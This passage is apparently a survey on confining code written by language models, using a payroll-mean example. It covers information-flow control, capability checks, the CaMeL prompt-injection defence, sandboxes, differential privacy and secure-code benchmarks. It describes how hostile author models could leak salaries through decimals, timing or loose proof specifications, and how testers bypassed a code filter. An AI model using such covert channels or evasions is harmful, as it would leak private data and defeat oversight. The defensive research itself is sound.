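Even a program that touches no other files can reveal secrets through the output it is supposed to produce. To deal with this, researchers divide a program's inputs and outputs into secret and public ones. A program satisfies *noninterference* if changing its secret inputs never changes its public outputs. The lecture slides *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* state this as a formula:

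If M₁ =ʟ M₂, ⟨M₁, c⟩ ⇓ M₁′ and ⟨M₂, c⟩ ⇓ M₂′, then M₁′ =ʟ M₂′.

Here c is the program, M₁ and M₂ are two possible memory states before it runs, and M₁′ and M₂′ are the states after it finishes. The symbol =ʟ means that the public parts of two states are equal.

Suppose that the salaries are secret, while the number of employees and anything the program prints are public. Consider two short programs:

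```python
# Program A
print(len(payroll))

# Program B
if payroll[0].salary > 100_000:
    print("Report complete.")
else:
    print("Report complete")
```

Program A prints the number of employees. It satisfies noninterference because no change to a salary affects that number. Program B doesn't print a salary either, but it violates noninterference because a full stop appears at the end of its message if the first employee's salary rises from $90,000 to $110,000.

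*Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* calls this kind of leak an implicit flow. In an explicit flow, the program copies the secret directly into something public. One full stop reveals only one bit, but seventeen such messages could reveal any whole-dollar salary below $131,072 (2¹⁷).

Nobody could detect such a leak by watching a single run, because the definition compares two, but a tool can look for it in the source code. The tool labels each variable as secret or public and rejects any program that writes to a public variable, or prints, inside a branch that depends on a secret. A simple tool of this kind would reject Program B even if both branches printed the same message, which would make the program harmless. No tool could avoid rejecting some harmless programs without sometimes missing a leak or failing to answer, because Rice's theorem applies here too.

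The formula also covers only what the memory contains when the program finishes, so a program that took longer for high salaries could satisfy it and still leak information about salaries.

### Authorising the release of a mean

The program that the finance department wanted fails this test because its public output, the mean salary, depends on secret inputs. If one of the 10,000 employees gets a raise of $10,000, the mean goes up by $1. Noninterference therefore forbids publishing the mean, just as it forbids printing the whole payroll.

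Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, use the average salary as an example of a secret that an organisation may need to release deliberately. Password checks also release information, since even a failed attempt reveals that the guess was wrong. The data's owner therefore has to authorise some exceptions, and the problem is to stop a program from using them to release anything else.

Suppose a tool allowed any program to release the mean of the salary variables h₁ to hₙ. A dishonest author could first overwrite all the others with h₁:

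```text
h2 := h1; h3 := h1; ... hn := h1
release (h1 + h2 + ... + hn) / n
```

The program does release a mean, but the mean is now the first employee's salary. Sabelfeld and Myers designed *delimited release* to prevent this (*A Model for Delimited Information Release*). It requires the program's public output to be the same for any two starting states that have the same public data and the same value for the authorised expression.

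For example, the salaries $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000 have the same mean as three salaries of $50,000. An honest program prints $50,000 in both cases. The dishonest one prints $40,000 in the first case and $50,000 in the second, so it fails. A program that swaps two salaries before taking the mean passes, because the swap doesn't change the mean.

Delimited release controls what a program may reveal, but Sabelfeld and Sands point out that it also matters who decides on the release, and where and when it happens. In their example, a policy allows a shop to log four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, a few purchases reveal the whole number. A proof about one program also can't stop someone from combining two authorised averages to work out one person's salary. Limits on queries or noise in the results can help prevent this.

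### Compiling each action before it runs

LACUNA, which Zhao and colleagues described in May 2026, checks code that a model writes while a larger program is already running. The developer leaves a gap in the program, gives the type of value that belongs there and describes the task in English:

```scala
val mean: Double = agent("compute the mean salary")
```

`Double` is a type of number. When the program reaches the gap, the model receives the task, the expected type, the surrounding code, and the names and types of the variables it can use. It replies with Scala code, which the compiler treats as if the developer had typed it there. If the code compiles, it runs and its result fills the gap. If not, the model receives the compiler's error messages and tries again, up to a set number of times.

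The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an account holds 100, and the task is to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model's code subtracts 50 but returns a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the account still holds 100. In a system that finds such errors only while the code runs, the subtraction could already have happened. Only rejected code is guaranteed to change nothing. Code that compiles can still stop halfway, for instance if a connection drops.

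An optional extension of Scala also controls what the code may do. It relies on *capabilities*, values that a program must hold to use a resource such as a file or a network connection. The model's code can't create capabilities, so its only permissions are the ones the surrounding program makes available at the gap. If the payroll program provides a capability for reading the payroll file but none for writing files, code that copies the payroll to a public folder won't compile.

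The model can't save a capability for later either. In another example, the task is to return a function that reads files. The compiler rejects the model's function because it would carry the file-reading capability out of the part of the program where the developer granted it.

Zhao and colleagues protect sensitive input with a wrapper from Odersky and colleagues' system. Code may process the wrapped data only with functions that hold no capabilities, and the result stays wrapped. A hosted model can therefore write code to analyse a confidential contract without receiving its text. Zhao and colleagues also let a trusted local model read the text inside the wrapper and write more code there, under the same restrictions.

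The design has weak points. Scala code can get around the checks by looking up other code by name at run time, or by starting an outside program. A compiler setting called safe mode forbids both, and Zhao and colleagues say that without it the code needs the same precautions as any other untrusted code. The extension that tracks capabilities is still experimental. The protection also depends on how tightly the developer sets the permissions. If the salaries are not in a wrapper and the program is allowed to print, it can print anyone's salary.

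Zhao and colleagues wrote about 400 test cases for the compiler, and it handled all of them as intended. They also tested the system with real models on two benchmarks. One of them, BrowseComp-Plus, has 830 difficult research questions about a fixed collection of documents. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated code. Questions needed 0.7 retries on average, and two-thirds needed none. The system answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the checks don't reduce accuracy, but their results can't show this because they didn't run the benchmark without the checks.

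The other benchmark, τ²-bench, does allow a comparison. It has 392 customer-service tasks in which the model talks to a simulated customer and uses tools. LACUNA solved 76.0% of them with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The same model solved 90.0% when it called the tools in the usual way, without writing Scala. The difference is about 55 tasks, although the abstract describes the results as "on par". The gap was largest in retail, where LACUNA solved 58.8% and ordinary tool calling 80.9%. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the code in retail, and each task took about seven retries.

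Some of this gap probably comes from the language rather than the checks, since models are trained on much less Scala than Python. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, solved 29.1% of tasks with LACUNA and 33.2% without it. On the telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the model's code. Rejected code does no harm, but it doesn't help the customer. I expect stronger coding models to narrow the gap.

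### When the planner is trusted and the data is not

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is designed to stop prompt injection. It reverses the usual roles by trusting the model that writes the procedure and distrusting the data the procedure handles.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and describes how CaMeL works. A planning model takes the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts values from it, but can't send instructions back to the planner. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.

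Keeping the two models apart protects the plan but not the values its steps use. Suppose the plan is to look up the finance director's email address in the staff directory and send the mean salary to it. Someone who can edit the directory can't add a step, but they can replace the address with their own.

CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A suitable policy could block an email containing payroll data if the recipient's address came from a source that outsiders can edit. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities too, but they are labels on data, whereas LACUNA's capabilities are more like keys.

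*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a sandbox isn't enough, because if it allows email, an injected instruction can send sensitive data in an email that looks normal. CaMeL decides what to allow while the plan is running, so earlier steps may already have taken effect when it refuses a later one. The paper also warns that even restricted Python is hard to analyse in advance, partly because the types of its variables can change as the program runs.

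The main test for both systems is AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which the data contains planted instructions. Zhao and colleagues list CaMeL's published results alongside their own. The percentages show how many of the users' tasks each system completed:

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 949 |
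| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 of 949 |
| o4-mini | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 949 |
| o4-mini | LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 of 949 |

Very few attacks succeeded against either system. The zero for CaMeL with Gemini slightly overstates its security, because an attacker has few opportunities when the system completes only 1.4% of its travel tasks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can steer the model into misusing a capability the task needs, and the attacks that succeeded against their system fit that limitation. The attacks came from an existing collection, and someone who studied these systems might do better.

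These results concern hostile data and don't cover cases where the model writing the program is hostile. CaMeL's policies would still apply to a malicious planner's plan and might block some of its tool calls, but AgentDojo doesn't test that. Zhao and colleagues also didn't try a backdoored model, although their design allows for one.

### How often models can write verified code

LACUNA checks types and permissions. A full proof of correctness requires much more work from the program's author. Necula expected this to be the hard part, but models can now do a good share of this work.

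Most of the research uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language in which the author writes a specification next to the code, and an automatic solver tries to prove that they agree. Verus works similarly for Rust programs. Lean is a proof assistant, and *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink et al., 2026) notes that proof assistants generally require authors to spell out more of the proof.

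The largest benchmark, Vericoding, has over 12,000 problems across Dafny, Verus and Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Each problem comes with a formal specification. The model writes the code and the proof, then has a fixed number of attempts to repair them using the verifier's error messages. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that in the original results, the models together solved 82.2% of the Dafny problems, 44.3% of the Verus problems and 26.8% of the Lean problems, counting a problem as solved if any model solved it. The best single model, GPT-5, solved 30.9% of the Verus problems and 17.9% of the Lean problems.

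Those scores date from 2025. The models behind them, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, are several generations old, so current models should do considerably better. In mathematics, leading systems already prove more than 90% of miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-level statements.

The ranking of the three languages by difficulty may hold longer than the scores. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compared them on the same classical algorithms with matching specifications, so differences between the problems could not explain the results. Dafny was again the easiest for models. The strongest models kept repairing their proofs when given more time to reason, while open models soon stopped improving.

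Many of the test programs are small. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) found that some earlier Dafny benchmarks averaged only 19 lines of code per task. That is enough to compute the mean of a payroll, but not to reconcile forty payroll formats.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The main objection to all this is that a proof covers only what the specification states. A reasonable Dafny specification for the mean salary would be:

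```dafny
method Mean(salaries: seq<real>) returns (m: real)
  requires |salaries| > 0
  ensures m * (|salaries| as real) == Sum(salaries)
```

The `requires` line is a condition on the input, here that the list isn't empty. The `ensures` line is a condition the result must meet, here that the mean times the number of salaries equals their sum. If Dafny verifies a program against this specification, the program computes the right mean for every non-empty list, which testing could not establish.

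Small changes to the condition or the promise can make the proof worthless. If the promise were only that `m >= 0.0`, a program that always returned zero would pass. If the condition were `|salaries| < 0`, every program would pass, because no list has a negative length and so the promise would never apply. `Sum` also needs a definition. If the model writes one that leaves out the last salary, Dafny will reject the correct program and accept one that makes the same mistake.

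Authors can also skip parts of the proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on the failures of verified code from models, cites the Dafny manual on three annotations that allow this. `{:axiom}` makes Dafny assume a statement without proof. `{:verify false}` turns off verification for part of a program, and `{:extern}` marks code from outside Dafny, which Dafny assumes meets its specification. All three have legitimate uses, but a company that accepts them from an untrusted author is relying on claims that Dafny hasn't checked.

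Even the good specification above has gaps. It describes only a list of numbers, so it can't rule out that an employee in two departments is listed twice, or that the figures are monthly instead of annual.

It therefore matters who writes the specification. In proof-carrying code, the recipient writes the policy, and in Vericoding the specification comes with the problem. But many users have only a request in plain English. Wesselink and colleagues start from a description of an algorithm and have models help write the specification, the code and the proof. Checking the proof can still catch honest mistakes, because a slip in the code will often contradict the specification. It won't catch a misunderstanding of the request that appears in both, and a hostile model could write a specification loose enough for harmful code to satisfy.

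Someone then has to read the specification. For a complicated program, it may be much shorter than the code, which would make the proof well worth having. For a program that computes a mean, the specification is about as long as the code, so the reader might as well check the code instead.

Rules about side effects are easier to get right than specifications of what a program should compute. A company can decide once, without the model's help, that payroll procedures may read the payroll file but may not write files or use the network, and then apply those rules to every new procedure. A program that computed a mean from the payroll file and also copied the file would break them, whatever its specification said about the mean.

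Proving that a program is correct requires a new specification for each task. Zhao and colleagues' checks don't establish that an answer is right, but the researchers suggest letting developers attach conditions to the type of the result, such as a permitted range. Requiring a mean salary between $30,000 and $200,000 would catch a file that had switched from annual salaries averaging $60,000 to monthly ones, but not a program that computed the median instead of the mean.

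## Confining a running program and limiting what its result reveals

Zhao and colleagues' compiler checks only Scala, so a company that receives Python or an already compiled program needs another defence. It can restrict what the program accesses while it runs, without anyone having to read or understand the code.

### What a sandbox enforces

A sandbox usually has rules about four resources. For the payroll program they might be:

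| Resource | Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read the payroll file; write only to a temporary folder that is emptied afterwards | Copying the payroll to a public folder |
| Network | No connections | Sending salaries to an outside server |
| Time | Stop after ten seconds | Running for ever |
| Memory | Use at most 500 MB | Slowing or crashing other programs |

*GUPT* (Mohan, Thakurta and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that runs outsiders' programs on sensitive data under similar rules. Its sandbox gives each copy of a program its own temporary folder, blocks network access, and lets the copy exchange messages only with a trusted program on the same machine. Across 6,000 runs of a clustering program, the sandbox added about 1.3% to the running time.

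Some developers filter the code for dangerous commands instead. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes an attack on a library that turns questions about data into Python and runs it. NVIDIA's security testers got past the library's filter by reaching forbidden functions through other libraries that the permitted ones had loaded. The maintainers blocked the first version of the attack in July 2024, but the testers showed in November that other routes still worked. The maintainers also released an extension that runs the code in a sandbox.

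The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much the program shares with the host machine. Programs in containers have separate views of files and networks but share the host's operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system on simulated hardware, which gives stronger separation but takes more resources. WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that can use only their own block of memory and the functions the host provides. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* recommends running model-written Python this way in the user's browser, as a lighter alternative to containers or virtual machines, but gives no measurements.

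A browser sandbox mainly protects the computer. Web pages can normally send requests to other sites, and NVIDIA's example downloads Python packages. A payroll program in such a page could send salaries to another site unless the developer also blocked its network connections.

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor that keeps a program and its data hidden from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. This helps a company that doesn't trust its cloud provider. But *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) points out that a model inside one can still reveal its sensitive inputs through its answers.

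### Leaks that a sandbox allows

Suppose the sandbox works perfectly, and the payroll program can only read the file and return one number. A hostile author could make the program round the mean to the nearest dollar and hide one employee's salary after the decimal point. The result 61,342.087500 is a believable mean, but anyone who knew the trick would learn that the employee earns $87,500. The program could also return the correct mean, but take a minute if that employee earns over $100,000 and a second otherwise.

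Neither trick does much harm if the only people who see the result are finance staff who can already open the payroll file. The tricks matter if the company publishes the mean, or sends it back to the author model and asks for a chart.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. In his version, a customer gives data to a service that someone else wrote. If the service computes wrong answers, the customer has them as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

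- *Storage* includes files, messages and anything the service remembers between calls. Even permission to read a file can be enough, if the service's owner can tell from another program whether the file is open.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the owner has a good reason to receive. Lampson's example is the bill, because the amount can encode information about the customer's data.
- *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information. For example, a service can change how heavily it uses the disk, and another program can detect the effect on the machine's speed.

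A published mean, like the bill, leaves the company for a good reason. Lampson's remedy for both the legitimate and the covert channels was *masking*, in which the customer decides in advance what goes into them. The customer can work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system can slow the service down to match a timetable the customer has set.

Lampson expected this to require a lot of resources and suggested that some customers might accept a slow leak of information instead. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably.

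Masking can't help with the mean itself, because the finance department needs the program to compute it and so can't specify it in advance. Noninterference would forbid releasing the mean at all. A more useful rule would let the mean depend on the salaries, but only slightly on any one of them.

### A limit on one person's influence

*Differential privacy* is a rule of this kind. It requires some randomness in the answer, and it compares the probabilities of the possible answers before and after a change to one person's record. Mohan and colleagues give the definition:

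Pr[A(T) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(T′) ∈ O]

Here A is the whole process that produces the answer, including the randomness. T and T′ are any two versions of the payroll that differ in one employee's record, and O is any set of possible answers. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection.

With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. If the published mean has a 30% chance of exceeding $62,000, changing one employee's salary to any other figure leaves that chance between about 27% and 33%. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so the guarantee is much weaker. The guarantee holds whatever else an observer knows, including every other salary.

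The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise to the true answer, as Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) do in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. The amount depends on the *sensitivity* Δ, the most that one person's record can change the answer. The noise y comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and the density

(1/2b) · e^(−|y|/b)

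The scale b is also the average size of the noise. If a change to one record moves the true answer by at most Δ, the density at any published value changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). Choosing b = Δ/ε makes this bound e^ε, as the definition requires.

Suppose trusted code treats any salary on the payroll above $200,000 as $200,000. One person can then move the mean of 10,000 salaries by at most $200,000/10,000 = $20. With ε = 1, the published mean is off by $20 on average, which hardly matters in most reports.

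The noise also prevents anyone from working out one person's salary from two means. The calculation multiplies each mean by about 10,000, so an average error of $20 becomes an error of about $200,000.

This works only if someone knows the program's sensitivity. The author model could write a program that returns 200,000 if Maria Lopez earns over $100,000 and 0 otherwise. One record then changes the answer by 200,000, and noise of scale 20 would not hide that difference. No tool can work out the exact sensitivity of every program, for the same reasons that no checker can be right about every program.

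### Running the program on a hundred blocks

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, introduced a way round this in 2007, called *sample and aggregate*. It runs the program on small samples of the data and combines the results so that no sample matters much. They combine the results with a special function that finds where most of them lie. Mohan and colleagues use a simpler version that takes the average. For the payroll, it could work like this:

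1. Divide the 10,000 employees at random into 100 blocks of 100.
2. Run the program separately on each block.
3. Change any result below 0 to 0, and any result above 200,000 to 200,000.
4. Average the 100 results and add Laplace noise.

Each employee is in exactly one block, so changing one record can change only one of the 100 results. The limits in step 3 mean that this result can move by at most 200,000. The average therefore moves by at most

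200,000 / 100 = 2,000

and the noise needs a scale of 2,000/ε. Nothing in this calculation depends on what the program does.

The program that looks for Maria Lopez returns 0 for the 99 blocks without her, and 200,000 for her block if she earns over $100,000. The average across the 100 blocks is 2,000 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. With ε = 1, the noise has an average size of 2,000, so it often hides the difference. An observer who first thought the two cases equally likely could become at most 73% sure of either one. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%.

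The limit holds only if the sandbox keeps the runs from influencing one another. Suppose the program finds Maria Lopez in block 17 and saves a note that makes every later run return 200,000. Her salary would then affect 84 results instead of one, and could move the average by $168,000. Each run therefore needs its own sandbox, with nothing left over from earlier runs.

The permitted range must not reveal private information either. Mohan and colleagues warn against using the richest household's income as the upper limit for incomes, because the limit would then disclose that household's income. They suggest basing the limit on public figures. An untrusted author can safely propose the range, since a wider range only adds noise and a narrower one distorts the answer.

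### The price in accuracy

With ε = 1, the average error in the mean salary is $2,000, a hundred times as much as with trusted code. If the true mean is about $60,000, that is around 3%. With ε = 0.1, the average error would be $20,000, which would make the answer useless.

More blocks would reduce the noise but give each run less data. For a mean, Mohan and colleagues found that blocks of one record are best, since the method averages the results anyway. In the payroll example, one-record blocks would bring the noise scale back down to 20/ε. But most other analyses need larger blocks. The method is particularly bad at finding the highest salary, because it would return the average of 100 separate maximums, which could be far below the true one.

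Mohan and colleagues tested their system on data about 26,733 chemical compounds, using an existing program that learns to predict which ones cause cancer. The program was 94% accurate when it ran on all the data and 75–80% accurate in their system. A run on one block without noise was only 82% accurate, so most of the drop in accuracy came from learning from less data.

A clustering program did much better. When the permitted range was tight, its results were close to those from an ordinary run. But that range came from the exact minimum and maximum of the data, the kind of limit the researchers warn against. A company that had to guess the range from public information might get worse results.

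Newer methods are designed to lose less accuracy. *Differential Privacy for Black-Box Statistical Analyses* (Kohli and Laskowski, 2023) uses the term *privacy wrapper* for a method that makes any untrusted program differentially private. In some of the paper's simulations, its wrapper was more accurate than a method that runs the program on separate samples.

*Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2025) describes wrappers that run a program on the full data and on versions with a few people removed. The published answer is accurate if removing those people hardly changes the program's output. If the output changes a lot, the published answer may be inaccurate, but it is still private.

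The problem is the number of runs, since there are about 50 million ways to remove one or two people from a payroll of 10,000, and strong privacy requires removing more than two. Linder and colleagues prove that no wrapper can achieve similar accuracy with far fewer runs, so a general method will probably take a lot of computation on large files.

### One record at a time

Airavat, a system that Roy, Setty and colleagues described in 2010, splits the work differently. It builds on MapReduce, a method for processing large files on many machines. An untrusted program, the *mapper*, handles one record at a time, and a trusted program, the *reducer*, combines the results and adds noise.

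For the mean salary, the mapper would return each employee's salary, and its author would declare in advance that the results lie between 0 and 200,000. The reducer would sum the salaries and add noise of scale 200,000/ε. Dividing by a known headcount of 10,000 would reduce the noise scale to 20/ε, the same as with trusted code. If a hostile mapper returned a million for Maria Lopez, the system would replace it with a number inside the declared range.

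The mapper must not carry information from one record to the next. Roy and colleagues changed the Java virtual machine, which runs Java programs, to detect violations. They also used an operating system feature that denies the mapper access to the network and nearly all files. In their tests, jobs took at most about 32% longer than on an unprotected system.

The design suits totals and averages, but a mapper that handles one record at a time can't find a median. Authors also get no warning if they declare the wrong range, because a warning would reveal something about the data. The lack of a warning would be a serious drawback for an author model that relies on feedback from trial runs, such as Yuan and colleagues' model.

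### Time, leftover notes and the budget

Adding noise to the answer does not hide how long the program takes. Roy and colleagues knew that a mapper could run for ever when it found a particular record, and that cloud bills could reveal how long a job took. They suggested billing in multiples of $10, which is close to Lampson's idea of restricting the bill. They thought these channels were too slow to be worth an attacker's trouble.

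In 2011, Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, in *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, replied that a single bit is too much if it answers the attacker's question. They described three attacks on systems that accept untrusted queries:

- In a timing attack, the query always returns zero but takes much longer if a certain person's record has a certain value.
- In a state attack, the query leaves a note when it finds the record, and this changes its results for all later records.
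- In a budget attack, the query asks extra questions when it finds the record, and the attacker checks how much of the privacy allowance is left.

The researchers carried out all three attacks against PINQ, an earlier system whose developers had warned that it was not ready for hostile users. Airavat prevented the budget attack by deducting from the budget before running each query. It also detected forbidden notes, but refused to release the answer as differentially private, and the attacker could tell from the refusal that the record was there.

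Stopping slow programs isn't enough, because a program can also send a signal by finishing early. Haeberlen and colleagues built a system called Fuzz that makes the work on each record take exactly the same time. Fuzz waits if the program finishes early, and if it runs late, Fuzz stops it and uses a default value chosen in advance. This is safe because changing one person's record can change only that record's result, and the noise already allows for that.

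Fuzz closes the other two channels through its programming language. Queries cannot leave information behind, and Fuzz calculates each query's privacy loss before running it. Haeberlen and colleagues tested it with five hostile queries. On an ordinary system, four of them took over a second longer when the target was in the data. In Fuzz, the difference was less than a millionth of a second for all five.

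Honest queries took between 2.5 and 6.8 times as long, mostly because of the waiting. The defence also assumes that the attacker can only send queries over a network. An attacker who could run another program on the same machine would have many more ways to observe the query, as Lampson's example of disk use suggests.

Mohan and colleagues use the same approach for blocks. They give each block a fixed number of processor cycles, stop any program that exceeds it, and use a constant in place of that program's output. In the payroll example, the company would get its answer at the same time whatever Maria Lopez earned.

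### Repeated questions, letters and payments

Each answer reveals a little, and the amounts add up. If one answer has ε = 0.3 and another has ε = 0.7, the two together are differentially private with ε = 1. The data's owner therefore sets a total, the *privacy budget*, and each question uses part of it. Roy and colleagues cite a proof that enough answers can reveal an entire dataset, so meaningful protection needs a limit.

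Suppose the payroll database has a total privacy budget of 1 and finance wants ten different averages, so each gets ε = 0.1. With trusted code, the average error would be $200, which is still usable, but with 100 blocks it would be $20,000. Haeberlen and colleagues attach the budget to the database, not to each user, because users could otherwise share their answers. When the budget runs out, the database can't answer any more questions.

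Rerunning a stored program uses no tokens, but every new noisy answer about the same people uses more of the privacy budget. A monthly report on a payroll that barely changes would use up the budget in a few months or years, depending on how much each report uses.

The guarantee applies to each record, so a person with several records gets less protection. An employee listed in two departments could be in two blocks and move the average by $4,000 instead of $2,000. Roy and colleagues let the data's owner group records that belong to the same person, and the limit then applies to the whole group.

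Text is harder to protect than numbers because information can be hidden in words in so many ways. Airavat never releases text from an untrusted mapper. Instead, the mapper's author must list the labels in advance, such as the names of the departments, and the system returns one number for each. When Roy and colleagues used a trusted mapper to publish common web searches, they could release fewer than 1% of about 109,000 distinct searches without endangering anyone's privacy.

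A letter telling Maria Lopez about her raise has to contain her salary, and her pay transfer has to be exact. Differential privacy would hide the salary that the letter is supposed to state, and a random error of even $20 in the transfer would be unacceptable. The company has to control who receives such outputs and check that they are correct, and differential privacy doesn't help with either task.

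To limit what a model's text reveals, Duddu and He train the model to resist requests for sensitive details and use a monitor to reword any answer that still seems to contain them. They report negligible leakage in three applications, including against attackers who knew the defence. But unlike the noise calculation, tests against known attacks can't establish a limit on leakage that holds for every program.

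### Services where people write the code

Organisations use DataSHIELD and OpenSAFELY to handle a similar problem when outside researchers write the procedures. Pawlak and colleagues cite both as forerunners of their design.

DataSHIELD lets researchers study groups of patients together when their records are in different places. Researchers send commands to each place and receive only combined results that are meant not to identify anyone. This limits what researchers can ask for, much as a fixed list of operations limits a planning model.

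OpenSAFELY lets researchers run general-purpose code on patient records. They develop the code on randomly generated dummy data with the same structure as the real records, then submit it to run in a secure environment. They receive the results only after a check that the output contains no identifiable information. The code is also published so that others can examine it. Researchers used the service during the COVID-19 pandemic to analyse the primary-care records of millions of patients in England.

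Dummy data lets an author run a program and read its error messages without seeing anything private, which metadata alone doesn't allow. But invented payroll records may not contain the odd cases that break a program, and an error message from running it on the real file can still leak data.

*Output checking* also has limits. A checker should notice the mean salary of a one-person department. Two means for groups that differ by one employee are harder to catch, because the checker needs a record of earlier releases. A salary hidden in the digits after the decimal point would look like ordinary precision, although rounding every result to the nearest dollar would remove it.

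Much of this still applies if a model writes the code, because neither a secure environment's restrictions nor the mathematical guarantees of sample and aggregate depend on who wrote the program. Pawlak and colleagues compare their metadata with the dummy data, their executor with the secure environment, and their control over what the model gets back with output checking.

The human safeguards are less certain to carry over to models. A researcher has professional training and a reputation to lose, and can explain a strange result to the person checking it. Pawlak and colleagues see an advantage in letting people who can't program use a model instead, but those people also can't read the code it writes. A model could also submit far more analyses than a research team, which would give checkers more work and use up a privacy budget sooner.

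The experiments on GUPT, Airavat and Fuzz date from 2010 to 2012 and used conventional programs and attacks that the researchers wrote themselves. They provide good evidence that the mechanisms can work, and useful figures for the mechanisms' overhead. They don't measure how often a current model would write a program that still gives useful answers on small blocks, or how well an output checker would work against a model trying to hide information in ordinary-looking results.

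## Benchmarks of the security flaws models introduce by mistake

A sandbox limits the damage a flawed program can do, but the program keeps the permissions it needs for its job, and a flaw can let an outsider misuse them. Suppose the payroll program writes a log line naming the department whenever it skips an employee with no salary. If someone has put a line break in the department field, followed by text that looks like a log entry, the log will contain a forged record. The program still computes the right mean, and a user who asks for a mean salary is unlikely to mention line breaks.

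This flaw, *log injection*, has its own number in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. Several benchmarks use the catalogue to measure how often models make such mistakes when nobody has asked for secure code.

### Working code and secure code

CWEval is a benchmark of 119 small programming tasks in five languages. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 32 models. In each task, the model receives the start of a function and a comment describing what the function should do, and writes the rest. The functional tests give the program ordinary inputs and check the results. The security test gives it an input designed to trigger one particular weakness. For the payroll log, that input could be a department name containing a line break, which a secure program would still write as a single entry.

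The most useful score is the *joint rate*, the share of programs that pass both the functional and the security tests. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 90 of them work, and 60 of those 90 also withstand the attack. The functional rate is 90% and the joint rate is 60%. A user would probably accept the other 30 working programs, which an attacker could exploit.

A security score alone can mislead, because a program that does nothing is very hard to attack. An empty payroll program writes no log entries, so nobody can use it to forge one. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* by running a dummy agent that wrote no code on 762 candidate tasks. The agent should have failed both kinds of test on every task. They dropped the eight tasks where it didn't, mostly because the software couldn't start and so the attack had no effect.

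Models also give different answers to the same request, so Santos de Moura and colleagues had each model write n = 100 programs per task. If b of the programs pass both tests, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen programs passes both is

1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. For a single attempt this is simply b/n. If only 2 of the 100 programs pass, the score is 2% for one attempt but 75% for fifty. A high score over many attempts therefore shows that a model can write a secure version, which doesn't help a user who runs the first program they get. The results below are for single attempts.

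### Scanning the code or attacking it

An easier method is to scan the source code without running it. A *static analyser* compares code with known insecure patterns, so it misses insecure code that matches none of them. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a comparison from SecurityEval, an earlier benchmark, that used code written by the assistant GitHub Copilot. Manual inspection found the weakness that each task targeted in 73.84% of samples, but CodeQL, a static analyser, found it in only 18.46%.

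Other analysers do better. The analyser in the CyberSecEval benchmark found 79% of the flaws that people had labelled, close to the 15 out of 20 that Trooskens and colleagues' scan caught. Static analysers can also raise false alarms, since a suspicious pattern doesn't prove that an attack would work.

Some tests that supposedly check a program's behavior only search its text. Wu and colleagues found many of these in the collection of vulnerabilities they started from, including one where adding a single comment line was enough to pass. They rewrote the tests so that each one attacks the running program. They then pasted the text of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the code still failed the new tests.

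Using a language model as the judge causes different errors. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) used DualGauge, a benchmark with such a judge. In two tasks, the judge marked every security test as passed on code that hadn't run. Attacking the running program gives better evidence, but only about the attacks the testers thought of.

### Rewriting code that once had a flaw

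Wu and colleagues published their benchmark in October 2026. It starts from 150 vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 come from public records of flaws in real software, and security experts based the other 35 on flaws in their own companies' Java code. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the flawed code and asked an *agent*, a model that can read files, run commands and test its work, to write it again. They did this at three scopes, which makes 450 tasks:

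| Scope | What the agent writes | Average amount removed |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The functions that the original fix changed | 155 lines |
| File | The complete files containing them | 1,782 lines |
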